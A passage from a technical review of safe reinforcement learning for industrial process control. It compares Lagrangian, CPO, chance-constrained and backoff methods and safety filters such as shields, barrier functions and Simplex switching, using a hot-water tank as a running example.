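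*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as a familiar fault in control engineering. The multiplier is the accumulated error between cost and budget, so the method is integral control, to which the paper adds the proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller. In the tank model, raising the multiplier by a further 0.1 for each step currently over budget lowers the first peak from 13.8 to 10.4, and from the seventh update the breaches stay within one step of the budget. Stooke and colleagues found similar damping on simulated robots.

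Making λ change more slowly does not help. In the tank model, cutting α to a quarter doubles the first excess over the budget, from about 9 steps to 18. The proofs that Lagrangian methods eventually reach a good policy still rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that training can therefore produce many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. The opposite extreme is to solve for the best λ exactly at each update. Because L is linear in λ, the answer is either zero or the highest value allowed. Yu and colleagues (2026) call this response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

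The evidence for the PID version is mixed. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Saute RL*, found no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method on their tasks, even after a lot of tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that the PID version's three gains rarely suit more than one task. Their alternative estimates and cancels the disturbance that is pushing the cost up. It also starts with a loose limit, near the policy's current cost, and gradually tightens it to the real one. They report competitive rewards and, at best, 74% fewer violations on a standard set of simulated tasks. None of this work used a process plant.

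The oscillation matters less in a simulator, where a breach does no harm and the engineer can test several policies from training and keep the best. On a physical tank, the 13.8 steps at the first peak would mean about 40 minutes a day outside the limits.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep the policy within budget throughout training. Like Yokogawa's FKDPP, it restricts how much each update can change the policy. It also recalculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so past excesses do not accumulate in the multiplier.

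The difficulty is to predict the cost of a policy that has never run. CPO uses *advantages*. The reward advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward action a brings in state s than the current policy's usual choice, and A_C(s, a) is the same for cost. From the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the new policy π that solves

maximise the average of A(s, a)

subject to J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

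and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The averages use the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. They are accurate only if the two policies visit similar states, so the last line keeps the new policy close to the old one. The KL divergence measures how much their action probabilities differ, and δ sets the size of the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to consider.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost is at most

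d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For realistic numbers the bound can be useless. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, however, the discounted total can never be more than 100. Bringing the excess down to 1 would take a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would hardly move.

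Even this bound applies only to the exact update, which takes too much computation for a neural network with thousands of parameters. In practice, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet both conditions. If no nearby policy seems to meet the budget, the next update aims only to reduce the cost. The bound does not account for errors in the sampled estimates, which come from a limited number of runs.

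The trust region also limits the average change in the policy. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives no strong guarantee for every state. If the tank is at 84 °C for one step in a thousand, an update could completely change the heater command at that temperature and barely affect the average.

In the robot experiments, CPO nevertheless brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there, while a Lagrangian method often over- or undershot. Starting the Lagrangian method with a very high penalty weight of 1,000 kept the simplest robot within its limit but lost much of its reward. Achiam and colleagues argue that a high starting weight is not enough, because the weight may have fallen by the time the policy learns a new behaviour. Under the Lagrangian method, their four-legged robot stayed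 roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then its cost jumped.

According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in a later comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list both CPO and the common Lagrangian methods as having no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training. An engineer choosing between them may as well start with a Lagrangian method, which is simpler, and measure any breaches of the limit.

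### Two policies with the same average

Suppose training has worked perfectly and produced two policies for the tank, both of which breach the limits for an average of 4.8 steps a day. The steady policy breaches them for 4 or 5 steps every day, or about a quarter of an hour. The erratic policy stays within them on nine days out of ten and breaches them for 48 steps on the other, almost two and a half hours. Both satisfy the CMDP, but a brief dip each day may go unnoticed, whereas two and a half hours of cold water would bring complaints from every building.

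The cost also doesn't depend on the size of a breach. A step at 85.1 °C counts the same as one at 94 °C, just below the trip. The engineer can make c the number of degrees outside the limit, but then ten steps at 86 °C count the same as one at 95 °C.

Training does produce policies with costs this uneven. On one simulated car task, Sootla and colleagues measured an average cost of 16.75 for CPO, but the worst tenth of runs had a cost of at least 53 and the worst hundredth at least 73. Their own method adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of runs had no cost, though its reward was slightly lower. The few runs that had any cost must have averaged at least 22, so even here the average is a poor guide to the worst runs.

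A *chance constraint* limits how often bad days occur. It requires P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε, where C is the number of breaching steps in a day. With ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.02, at most 2% of days may have more than 10 breaching steps. A *joint* chance constraint limits the probability of any breach during the day. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of C over the worst fraction ε of days, so it also reflects how bad those days are. Which of the two policies is acceptable depends on the requirement chosen.

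| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 4.8 steps a day | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10 steps on at most 2% of days | Yes | No (10%) |
| Any breach on at most 10% of days | No (100%) | Yes |
| Average of at most 10 steps over the worst tenth of days | Yes (5) | No (48) |
| No breach at any step | No | No |

The requirement in the third line can favour the policy with the worse days, even though it sounds stricter. It would suit a limit where any breach spoils the product and a longer breach does no more damage. For hot water, CVaR or the 2% rule fits better.

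### Training for rare events

Rare events are hard to learn from because few runs contain them. If 2% of days are bad, a batch of 100 simulated days has two on average, but it could easily have none or five. The algorithm would then raise or lower the penalty largely by chance. The problem gets worse as the permitted probability shrinks. CVaR has the same problem because it uses only the worst days.

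One solution is to constrain the expected number of breaching steps, which is easier to measure than the probability of any breach. Wachi and colleagues show that this probability is never greater than the expected number. A budget of 0.1 breaching steps a day therefore guarantees that breaches occur on at most a tenth of days, and any CMDP algorithm can use it. However, this budget is much stricter than necessary. It would rule out the erratic policy, which has a breach on exactly a tenth of days but uses 48 times the budget.

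Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which every run helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality puts an upper bound on the probability of a bad day:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for μ below ℓ

If the steady policy has 5 breaching steps on four days out of five and 4 on the fifth, then σ = 0.4 and the probability of reaching 10 steps is at most 0.6%, which meets the 2% rule. For the erratic policy, σ = 14.4 and the bound is 88%, so the method would reject it. The true probability is 10%, so the bound can be far above the actual risk.

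Their algorithm, Canary, adds this bound to CPO. They trained it 30 times on each of three simulated tasks, allowing a 2% probability of violating the constraint. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run fast on a limited battery. Over the second half of training, Canary exceeded the battery limit in 0.2% of runs and CPO in 3.0%, but Canary's average reward was 81 and CPO's was 203. An algorithm with no constraint earned 1,321 and exceeded the limit in 69% of runs. On each of the other two tasks, 87% of Canary's training attempts met the 2% rule, which made it more reliable than most of the alternatives.

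A less cautious assumption than Canary's would have badly underestimated violations on the same data. If battery use had followed a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation, violations would have occurred about once in a billion runs, but they occurred about once in 500. An engineer who fits a normal distribution to a plant's ordinary days could similarly underestimate how often bad days occur.

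### Training against a stricter limit

Process engineers already keep a setpoint some distance from a limit, and the same margin, called backoff, works in RL. If the tank's real minimum is 45 °C, the policy trains against a minimum of 46 °C, so the temperature can dip up to 1 °C below the training limit without breaching the real one. Backoff suits frequent small breaches better than rare large ones. The tank cools by 15 °C in an hour without heat at average demand, and an extra degree would make little difference.

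The backoff has to be just large enough to cover the randomness of the process. According to *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), an excessive backoff can leave the problem with no solution. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) trains several policies with different backoffs and uses their results to predict which values to try next. Demand alone can change the tank's next temperature by 1.5 °C, so no controller can guarantee keeping it within a narrower band.

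*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) tested backoffs on a simulated bioprocess. Microbes in a tank make phycocyanin, a blue pigment, over a 240-hour batch. Every 20 hours the controller sets the light intensity and the nitrate inflow. The nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of pigment to biomass must not exceed 11 mg/g. The starting concentrations and three of the growth parameters vary at random from batch to batch.

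One neural network learns Q, the total reward to expect from each action. For each limit, another network learns to predict the worst violation during the rest of the batch, because adding nitrate now may cause a breach several steps later. At each step, the controller picks the action with the highest Q among those whose predicted worst violation plus backoff is zero or less. After training, Pan and colleagues simulated 1,000 batches and adjusted the backoffs until 99% of batches stayed within the limits.

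In this study the stricter limits were applied only after training. During training the limits were looser than the real ones, because the backoffs started negative and rose towards zero. This presumably gave the networks more data about what happens near and beyond the real limits. Because the stricter limits are added after training, a new safety requirement might be met by changing only the backoffs, without retraining the networks.

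The study also covered a simulated chemical reactor with a temperature limit of 420 K, a volume limit of 800 L and a permitted violation rate of 10%. It compared the results with those of nonlinear MPC.

| Process and controller | Batches with a breach | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Bioprocess, RL without backoffs | 82% | 0.169 |
| Bioprocess, RL with backoffs | 1% | 0.166 |
| Bioprocess, nonlinear MPC | 53% | 0.168 |
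| Reactor, RL without backoffs | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor, RL with backoffs | 9% | 532 |
| Reactor, nonlinear MPC | 66% | 714 |

Backoffs reduced the product by less than 2% in the bioprocess and by 22% in the reactor, where 9% of batches still had a breach. If the reaction ran out of control at 420 K, that would be far too many, and a plant would need separate protection.

The comparison with MPC is unfair because Pan and colleagues gave the MPC controller the average values of the uncertain parameters and no backoff. It therefore aimed for the limit itself, and ordinary variation took it over about half the time. Backoffs work in MPC too, as the scaled heater example showed. The study shows that backoffs make RL much safer, but not that RL handles limits better than a well-designed MPC controller.

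The 1% figure also depends on the simulator. Pan and colleagues estimated violation rates from 400 simulated batches, so 1% means about four batches, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.5%. More simulation would narrow that range but would not show what happens if real microbes vary more than the simulated ones. The data-centre trial by Zhan and colleagues is more informative on this point because it measured both savings and breaches on real equipment.

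### A limit at every step

Many plant limits must never be breached. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of pressure in a chemical plant, where exceeding the limit once may cause an explosion. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most constraints in power systems must hold at every instant, although some studies replace them with limits on a total over time because these are easier to train with.

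In theory, a CMDP can forbid all breaches of a limit by setting the cost budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means no breaches. But the Lagrangian update then becomes λ + αJ_C, so the penalty weight λ can never go down. Every breach during exploration raises it permanently, and the policy becomes more and more cautious even after it has learned to stay within the limit.

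Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so the penalty for a breach can be high at 84 °C, where one wrong command matters, and zero at 65 °C. A real plant has too many states to list a multiplier for each, so a second neural network has to estimate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the usual update then causes severe oscillations. The network generalises between similar states, so an overshoot at 84 °C also raises the multiplier at 83 °C, where it may have been right.

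Su and colleagues conclude that penalties and Lagrangian methods can encourage a policy to respect a limit but cannot guarantee that it will. For limits that must always hold, they point to methods that correct the policy's command before it takes effect.

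## How can an unsafe command be stopped before it reaches the plant?

A *safety filter* checks each command the policy sends to the equipment and changes any that could lead to a breach. It can hold a limit at every step, however bad the policy is. To do this, it needs a model that bounds how much the plant's state can change before the next command, and a set of states in which a safe command always exists. If either is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. In a 48-day trial on household batteries and car chargers, houses exceeded their grid limit partly because the filter's model left out some of the electrical current.

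### Clipping, rate limits and masks

Clipping replaces a command outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. It needs no model, but it guarantees only that the command stays within the range. If an engineer clips the tank heater's command at 0.75, just enough to balance the highest demand, the water still warms by 1.5 °C per step when nobody draws any, and would go from 65 °C to above 85 °C in 42 minutes.

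A rate limit caps how much the command can change from one step to the next, which protects valves and heaters from wear. It needs no model, but it can make a breach worse. Suppose the heater is at full power, the tank is at 80 °C and the policy switches the heater off. If the command may change by only 0.1 per step, the heater runs at 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to zero, and with no demand the tank reaches 89 °C. Any temperature check therefore has to account for the rate limit by treating the previous command as part of the state.

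*Action masking* removes unsafe options before the policy chooses. It suits policies that choose from a list, such as 11 heater levels from 0 to 1. A rule marks each level as allowed or forbidden in the current state, and the program sets the probability of the forbidden levels to zero and scales up the rest. The rule here uses the tank equation to predict the temperature one step ahead, assuming nobody draws water. At 84 °C, any level above 0.5 would take the tank past 85 °C, so six levels remain. If the policy gave full power a probability of 90% and every other level 1%, each of the six now has a probability of one in six. The policy can never choose a forbidden level, but this keeps the temperature safe only if the rule correctly identifies which levels are unsafe.

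### Shields and invariant sets

Checking only one step ahead is not always enough. Suppose the heat arrives one step after the command. If the tank is at 82 °C and the last command was for full power, it will reach 84 °C at the next step whatever the policy does now. A check that looks only at that next temperature would allow another full-power command, which would take the tank to 86 °C one step later.

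To rule this out, the designer looks for an *invariant set*, a set of states in which the controller can keep the plant for ever, whatever the allowed disturbances. A *shield* is a filter built on such a set for a plant with a finite list of states and actions. According to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to RL in 2018. A standard way to compute the set has three steps:

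1. Start with all the states that are within the limits.
2. Remove every state in which no command keeps all the possible next states in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

The remaining states form the largest invariant set. During operation, the shield passes a command if every possible next state is in the set, and otherwise replaces it with one that meets this condition. If the plant starts in the set, it will always stay within its limits, as long as the model includes everything the real plant can do. Some shields use probabilities instead and give a weaker guarantee.

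For the original tank, which has no delay, the first pass removes nothing. The heater can keep up with demand at 45 °C and stay off at 85 °C, so the whole range is invariant.

If demand can instead reach 2.5 °C per step, the tank can lose 0.5 °C per step even at full heating. The first pass removes temperatures below 45.5 °C, because the tank could fall from there to below 45 °C. The second pass removes those below 46 °C, and so on. After 76 passes only 83 to 85 °C is left. The next pass removes that too, because demand alone can change the temperature by 2.5 °C in one step, which is more than the width of the remaining range. No invariant set exists, so no filter can hold the lower limit.

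The owner could buy a bigger heater or find out more about the demand. If the high demand never lasts more than an hour, the tank loses at most 10 °C at full heating, so a tank that starts at 55 °C stays within the limit. It then needs an hour of full heating at a demand of 1.5 to return to 55 °C. A shield with this information could keep the tank within the limit by switching to full heat whenever the temperature fell to 55 °C.

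Computing the set is the main obstacle. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for computing it exactly at about six continuous variables, far fewer than a distillation column may have.

Work on chemical processes has so far used small examples. In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) used an invariant set on a simulated chemical reactor. During training, the set shaped the reward and determined where each run started and when it was reset. After training, a backup table derived from the set kept the reactor stable. They report that training needed much less data. A follow-up, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023), added a stability proof for an uncertain process, but its reactor had only two state variables. Bo and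 colleagues note that researchers have studied such filters mainly in robotics and much less in process control.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* avoids listing the safe states. The designer writes a function h(x) that measures the margin to the limit, positive inside it and zero on it, and restricts how fast the margin may shrink. For a plant whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the definition in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that, in every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some available command u satisfies

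∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin, so the plant may approach the limit quickly when it is far away but must stop when it reaches the limit. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter sends the one closest to the policy's command. Yu and colleagues call this *projection* and found it to be the most popular way of handling safety constraints in RL for power systems.

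For a controller that acts in steps, the designer can limit how much of the margin disappears in one step. For the tank's upper limit, let h = 85 − T, and let it shrink by at most 60% a step. The worst case is no demand, when the margin shrinks by 2u, so

2u ≤ 0.6 (85 − T)

At 84 °C the policy's command is u = 1, which would take the tank to 86 °C. The filter allows 0.3, and the tank reaches 84.6 °C. If the policy commands full power again, the filter allows 0.12 and the tank reaches 84.84 °C. Each step leaves at least 40% of the remaining margin below 85 °C, so the temperature never passes that limit. Demand only cools the tank, so this holds for any demand.

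The percentage is a design choice. The next table compares three values, assuming that the policy always commands full power and there is no demand. The last column gives the strongest heater, in °C per step at full power, for which the filter would still enforce the limit if its formula assumed 2 °C per step.

| Allowed shrinkage | Command at 84 °C | Temperature 3 steps later | Full power allowed up to | Strongest heater tolerated |
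|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 84.49 °C | 75.0 °C | 10 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 84.94 °C | 81.7 °C | 3.3 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 85.00 °C | 83.0 °C | 2 |

A lower percentage protects against a larger error in the model, but it starts slowing the heating further from the temperature limit, which an owner who wants to store cheap heat at night would notice. The calculation also assumes that no other controller is heating the same tank.

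The lower limit needs a second barrier, T − 45, with the highest demand as its worst case. If that demand is 1.5, the rule is 2u ≥ 1.5 − 0.6(T − 45), and the heater can always satisfy it. If it is 2.5, the heater eventually cannot. At 50 °C the rule allows u = 0, because the 5 °C margin may shrink by up to 3 °C and the tank cools by only 2.5 °C. At 47.5 °C the rule requires u to be at least 0.5. The tank then falls to 46 °C, where the minimum is 0.95, and to 45.4 °C, where it is 1.13, which is more than the heater can supply. The filter's optimisation problem is then *infeasible*, meaning that no command satisfies its conditions.

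T − 45 is therefore not a valid barrier function for that demand, even though the formula worked for three steps. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as the main difficulty with barrier functions, which are easy to use but hard to find when the commands have limits. Finding one amounts to finding an invariant set.

### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a safe plan while the plant runs. It resembles MPC, but it minimises the change to the policy's command instead of a cost for the plant. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem for a linear plant as

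minimise (û − u₀)²

subject to x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k for the next N steps

all states and commands within their limits

x_N in X_f

Here û is the policy's command, u₀ is the command the filter sends, and A and B are the model's matrices. The last line requires the plan to end in X_f, a set in which a known controller can keep the plant forever. X_f can be a small invariant set around normal operation, which is easier to find than the largest invariant set.

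The final condition ensures that if the model is right and a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. After the filter sends the first command of a plan, the rest of that plan is still safe, and the known controller can extend it by one more step.

With the delayed heater, a two-step plan is enough to find the problem that the simple check missed. At 82 °C, with full power already commanded but not yet in effect, the filter predicts 84 °C after one step and 84 + 2u °C after two, where u is the new command. It therefore limits u to 0.5.

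Yin and colleagues tested such a filter on a simulated set of four connected water tanks. They added random errors to a conventional controller's commands until the plant was outside its limits in 41% of steps. With the filter, the plant stayed within its limits in every step. Each decision took about 2.6 million arithmetic operations, which is a small load for a controller that acts every few minutes but may be too much for one that acts every few milliseconds.

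Limits can also change while the plant runs, and barrier functions do not handle this easily, according to *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026). Lowering the tank's maximum to 80 °C changes one number in the problem the filter solves. But if the water is already at 84 °C, no plan satisfies the new limit, and the filter must have a rule for that case. One option is a soft limit, which the filter may exceed at a high penalty in its calculation. The filter then always finds a command but no longer guarantees that the temperature stays within the limit.

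A filter that corrects only the next command can also make the plant jerk, because the commands oscillate as the policy pushes towards the limit and the filter pushes back. The loader paper recommends correcting the commands over the whole plan, which requires predicting what the policy will do at each later step.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The *Simplex architecture* either applies the learned controller's command unchanged or replaces it with one from a conventional fallback controller that has a safety proof. At each step, a decision module uses a model of the plant to predict where the learned controller's command would take it. If that state is outside the region from which the fallback can keep the plant safe, the module switches to the fallback. A plant that starts inside the region then stays safe, provided that the model's error bounds hold. Only the fallback needs a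 safety proof, and it can be a simple controller.

The proportional rule u = 0.1 × (65 − T), clipped to the heater's range, could serve as the tank's fallback controller. If the tank starts between 45 and 85 °C, the rule keeps it in that range for any demand up to 1.5. When the policy commands full power at 84 °C, the module predicts that the temperature could reach 86 °C and hands over to the fallback, which switches the heater off. The barrier filter would have allowed a power of 0.3. To avoid switching back and forth, the module might wait until the tank is below 80 °C before returning control to the policy. At average demand, this takes 18 minutes and the tank cools by 4.5 °C.

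Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied this design to a small electricity network on a high-fidelity simulator. An RL policy controlled the voltage from a set of solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of its target. The fallback was a *droop controller*, a proportional controller common in power systems. The decision module used a barrier function h for the fallback and handed over if

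ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

or if the state was too close to its outer bounds. Here ĥ is the approximate value of h one step ahead, and λ is the largest possible error of that approximation. To return control, the module waited until h was large enough to stay positive for several steps at its current rate of change.

To see whether this rule would switch too early, the team replaced the policy with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over after 127.4 steps on average. Without it, the voltage would have passed its limit after 130.2 steps, about 9 milliseconds later at 3.2 milliseconds a step. In 100 ordinary runs, the module never switched to the fallback. In the simplest network, the policy brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback.

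λ covers the error of the approximation but not errors in the model of the network. Damare and colleagues compared the model with the simulator and found voltage differences of at most 0.08% in the network used for the switching test. The handover came 0.46% below the limit, so there was room for such an error. A real network could differ from both the model and the simulator.

### What a policy learns behind a filter

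A filter can protect the plant during training as well as in service. Oh and colleagues proved that this need not reduce performance, although many engineers expect it to. Their theorem assumes a *perfect* filter, which changes a command only if the plant could otherwise leave the largest invariant set. Such a filter never changes the commands of a policy that stays in the set, so the best safe policy performs as well with the filter as without it. No policy can perform better than this with the filter, because the filter makes every policy safe. Training that finds the best policy with the filter therefore finds the best safe policy.

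The barrier filter on the tank isn't perfect in this sense. It forbids u = 0.5 at 84 °C, even though that command is safe, so the best policy with the filter stores heat a little more slowly. The theorem also doesn't cover how long training takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. One filter simulated each command followed by a learned fallback, and passed the command only if the car could then come to a stop. It had no breaches in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It did have breaches, though fewer than constrained policy optimisation. Rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the other methods. The first filter depended on knowing that a stationary car is safe, and many plants have no equivalent safe state. In the tank, for example,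 switching the heater off protects the upper temperature limit but eventually breaches the lower one.

Filters also hide information from the learning algorithm. At 84 °C, commands of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 all become 0.3 and earn the same reward. Nothing in the data shows that 0.4 was closer to being safe, so training doesn't push the policy away from 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty w(u − u_safe)² from the reward, where u_safe is the corrected command. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.49 for a command of 1 and 0.01 for a command of 0.4.

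One study compared two ways of training a controller with a filter that corrects unsafe commands. It used four simulated tasks, including holding a building's temperature at low electricity cost. The simpler method treats the filter as part of the plant. The other builds the filter into the policy, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the policy's output changes the corrected command. With an algorithm that learns a single command for each state, the simpler method did clearly better on the building task. With extra penalties, the second method matched or beat the simpler one, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing. An engineer could reasonably start with the simpler method and a penalty.

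A policy trained behind a safety filter may depend on it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the drone's position limits. Some policies trained without a filter. Others trained behind a predictive filter, were penalized when it corrected them, and started each run from a state that the filter could keep safe.

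| Training | Training steps in breach | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

The policy that scored best with the filter was almost useless without it. A heavier penalty removed that dependence but lowered the score slightly. The limits were breached in 0.22% of steps because they had been made soft.

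All the drone policies breached the limits when flying without the filter, whatever the penalty for interventions during training. These results contradict Yu and colleagues' suggestion that a well-trained policy no longer needs its shield if training penalised every intervention. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) trained a policy to schedule energy storage while keeping enough charge in reserve for a loss of the grid connection. Training behind the filter made this policy safer, but not safe enough to run alone. The largest shortfall was 0.00000006 with the full filter, which is rounding error, and 0.40 without the part that protected the reserve. A policy trained with no filter reached 0.67.

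*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter as well as the policy. A neural network learns from stored experience, including earlier breaches, which commands are safe. The policy learns with this filter in place, from a reward with no safety term, which avoids balancing reward against safety in one policy. But the filter needs examples of breaches, and for a plant those would have to come from a simulator or from past incidents.

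### When the filter's model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a filter is only as reliable as its model. RL is appealing largely because it can work without a good model, but a filter is hardest to build in those cases.

The household trial shows how such errors arise. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) reproduced the electrical systems of four houses, each with a real battery and solar panels and an imitation car charger. They tested four controllers in turn: RL, MPC, simple rules and a learned decision tree. The same filter changed every controller's commands to keep the power drawn from the grid below a limit. The RL policy kept learning on the real equipment.

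The filter's equations counted only active power, which does useful work. The loads also drew reactive power, which adds current without doing work, and one house's main circuit breaker tripped. Halfway through, the team added reactive power to the equations, which lowered the usable limit from 9.2 to about 8.7 kW. One battery also suddenly lost 500 W of output when its charge fell to 10%. Another would not restart if it stopped discharging while its charge was below 10%, until it had recharged above that level. Neither behaviour was in the manufacturers' documents, so the filter relied on power that the batteries could not deliver.

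Over the 48 days, the energy drawn above the limit totalled 593.9 Wh with RL and 27.1 Wh with the decision tree. Both used the same filter, so the difference is probably due to how often each controller pushed the house towards its limit. Electricity also cost 25.5% more with RL than with the other methods, though the policy had only 12 days in each house to learn.

A wrong model can even make a filter harmful. Yin and colleagues tested a predictive filter on a pole balanced on a moving cart, using a linear model of this nonlinear system. In one tracking test with large command errors, the system was outside its limits in 68% of steps with the filter and 23% without it. With larger errors, the filter could find no safe plan. Yin and colleagues attribute such failures to the filter's short planning horizon, because small corrections can gradually lead to a state from which no safe plan exists.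 The linear model may also have contributed.

A *robust* filter plans for a range of models. The designer bounds the error in each prediction, and the filter accepts a plan only if every state within those bounds stays inside the limits. The guarantee therefore holds only while the real errors stay within the bounds. In flights of a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest prediction error of 0.127, but because of outliers they set the bound at 0.052, three standard deviations above the mean. The largest error was more than twice what the filter allowed for. This may be a sensible compromise, but it means the guarantee covers most steps rather than all of them.

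Yin and colleagues instead used RL to learn the numbers in the predictive filter's constraints from data, without a plant model. The learned filter had no breaches in any test, including those in which the model-based filter failed, and on the four water tanks it needed about 120 times less computing. However, it interfered more. When command errors on the tanks were large, the sum of its squared corrections was about three to four times that of the model-based filter. The method for proving the learned filter safe also needs A and B, the matrices of a linear plant model, so an engineer without a model can train the filter but cannot verify it this way.

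A barrier function learned from stored plant data may be wrong in conditions that the data doesn't cover. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara, 2025) therefore trains the function to keep the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. In the paper's tests, this method was safer than earlier ones and had little effect on performance. On a plant, though, it could also prevent a policy from finding a better way to operate that the operators never tried. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2023) allows for the neural network's error in its theory. It learns a barrier function from records of safe and unsafe operation of a chemical process, but few plants will have many records of unsafe operation.

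For the tank, the saving lost to a safety margin is easy to calculate. If the sensor may read 1 °C low, the barrier filter could let the true temperature approach 86 °C, so the designer should set the filter's limit at 84 °C. With the day and night prices used earlier, storing heat between 45 and 85 °C saves 40 points, and each degree removed from that range reduces the saving by 1 point. If the designer knows the sensor and heater so poorly that the filter needs a 5 °C margin at each end, the saving falls to 30 points. A better sensor or a new measurement of the heater's output could recover most of the lost 10 points.

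## How is a controller trained without risk, and does the training carry over to the plant?

Engineers can avoid dangerous exploration by training a policy in a simulator, training it on records of past operation, or letting it explore the plant in small steps from settings that already work. All three methods have produced controllers that ran real equipment, but a policy that runs stably may still do worse than the controller it replaced. In a trial published in 2026, a policy that cut heating costs by 18% in simulation saved nothing on the real plant and supplied cooler water than simple rules did.

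### Training in a simulator

Breaching a limit in a simulator does no harm, so the policy can explore freely. Yokogawa and Meta both trained policies this way, Meta for its data centres. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a policy has set the airflow at one group of sites since 2021. Training started from recorded states of the data centre. A physics-based model of the building predicted the results of various actions in each state, and the algorithm used the best-scoring actions as examples for the next version of the policy. On average, the fans used 20% less energy and the sites used 4% less water, while temperatures stayed within specification.

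This case was relatively easy because the policy chose only the airflow setpoint, while separate loops controlled temperature and humidity. Meta also knows the geometry, materials and equipment of its buildings, so it could build a good model. A coal-fired boiler is much harder to simulate, partly because some zones are too hot for sensors.

### Learning from operating logs

*Offline RL* trains a policy on a fixed set of records, without letting it act on the plant during training. Bloor and colleagues recommend it for processes where exploration would be too expensive or dangerous, since many plants already store years of these records.

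The main difficulty, as with simulators learned from such data, is that the algorithm must estimate the value of untried actions without data on their results. Training favors the actions with the highest estimated value, so it tends to select those whose value is overestimated, and no trial on the plant corrects the mistake. The errors also accumulate across updates. If each update overstates the value by 0.1, the final estimate is too high by 0.1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

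A common remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Training then maximises the average of

k Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action that the operators took in state s and π(s) is the policy's choice. With a small k, the policy copies the operators and saves nothing. With a large k, it relies on the doubtful estimates again.

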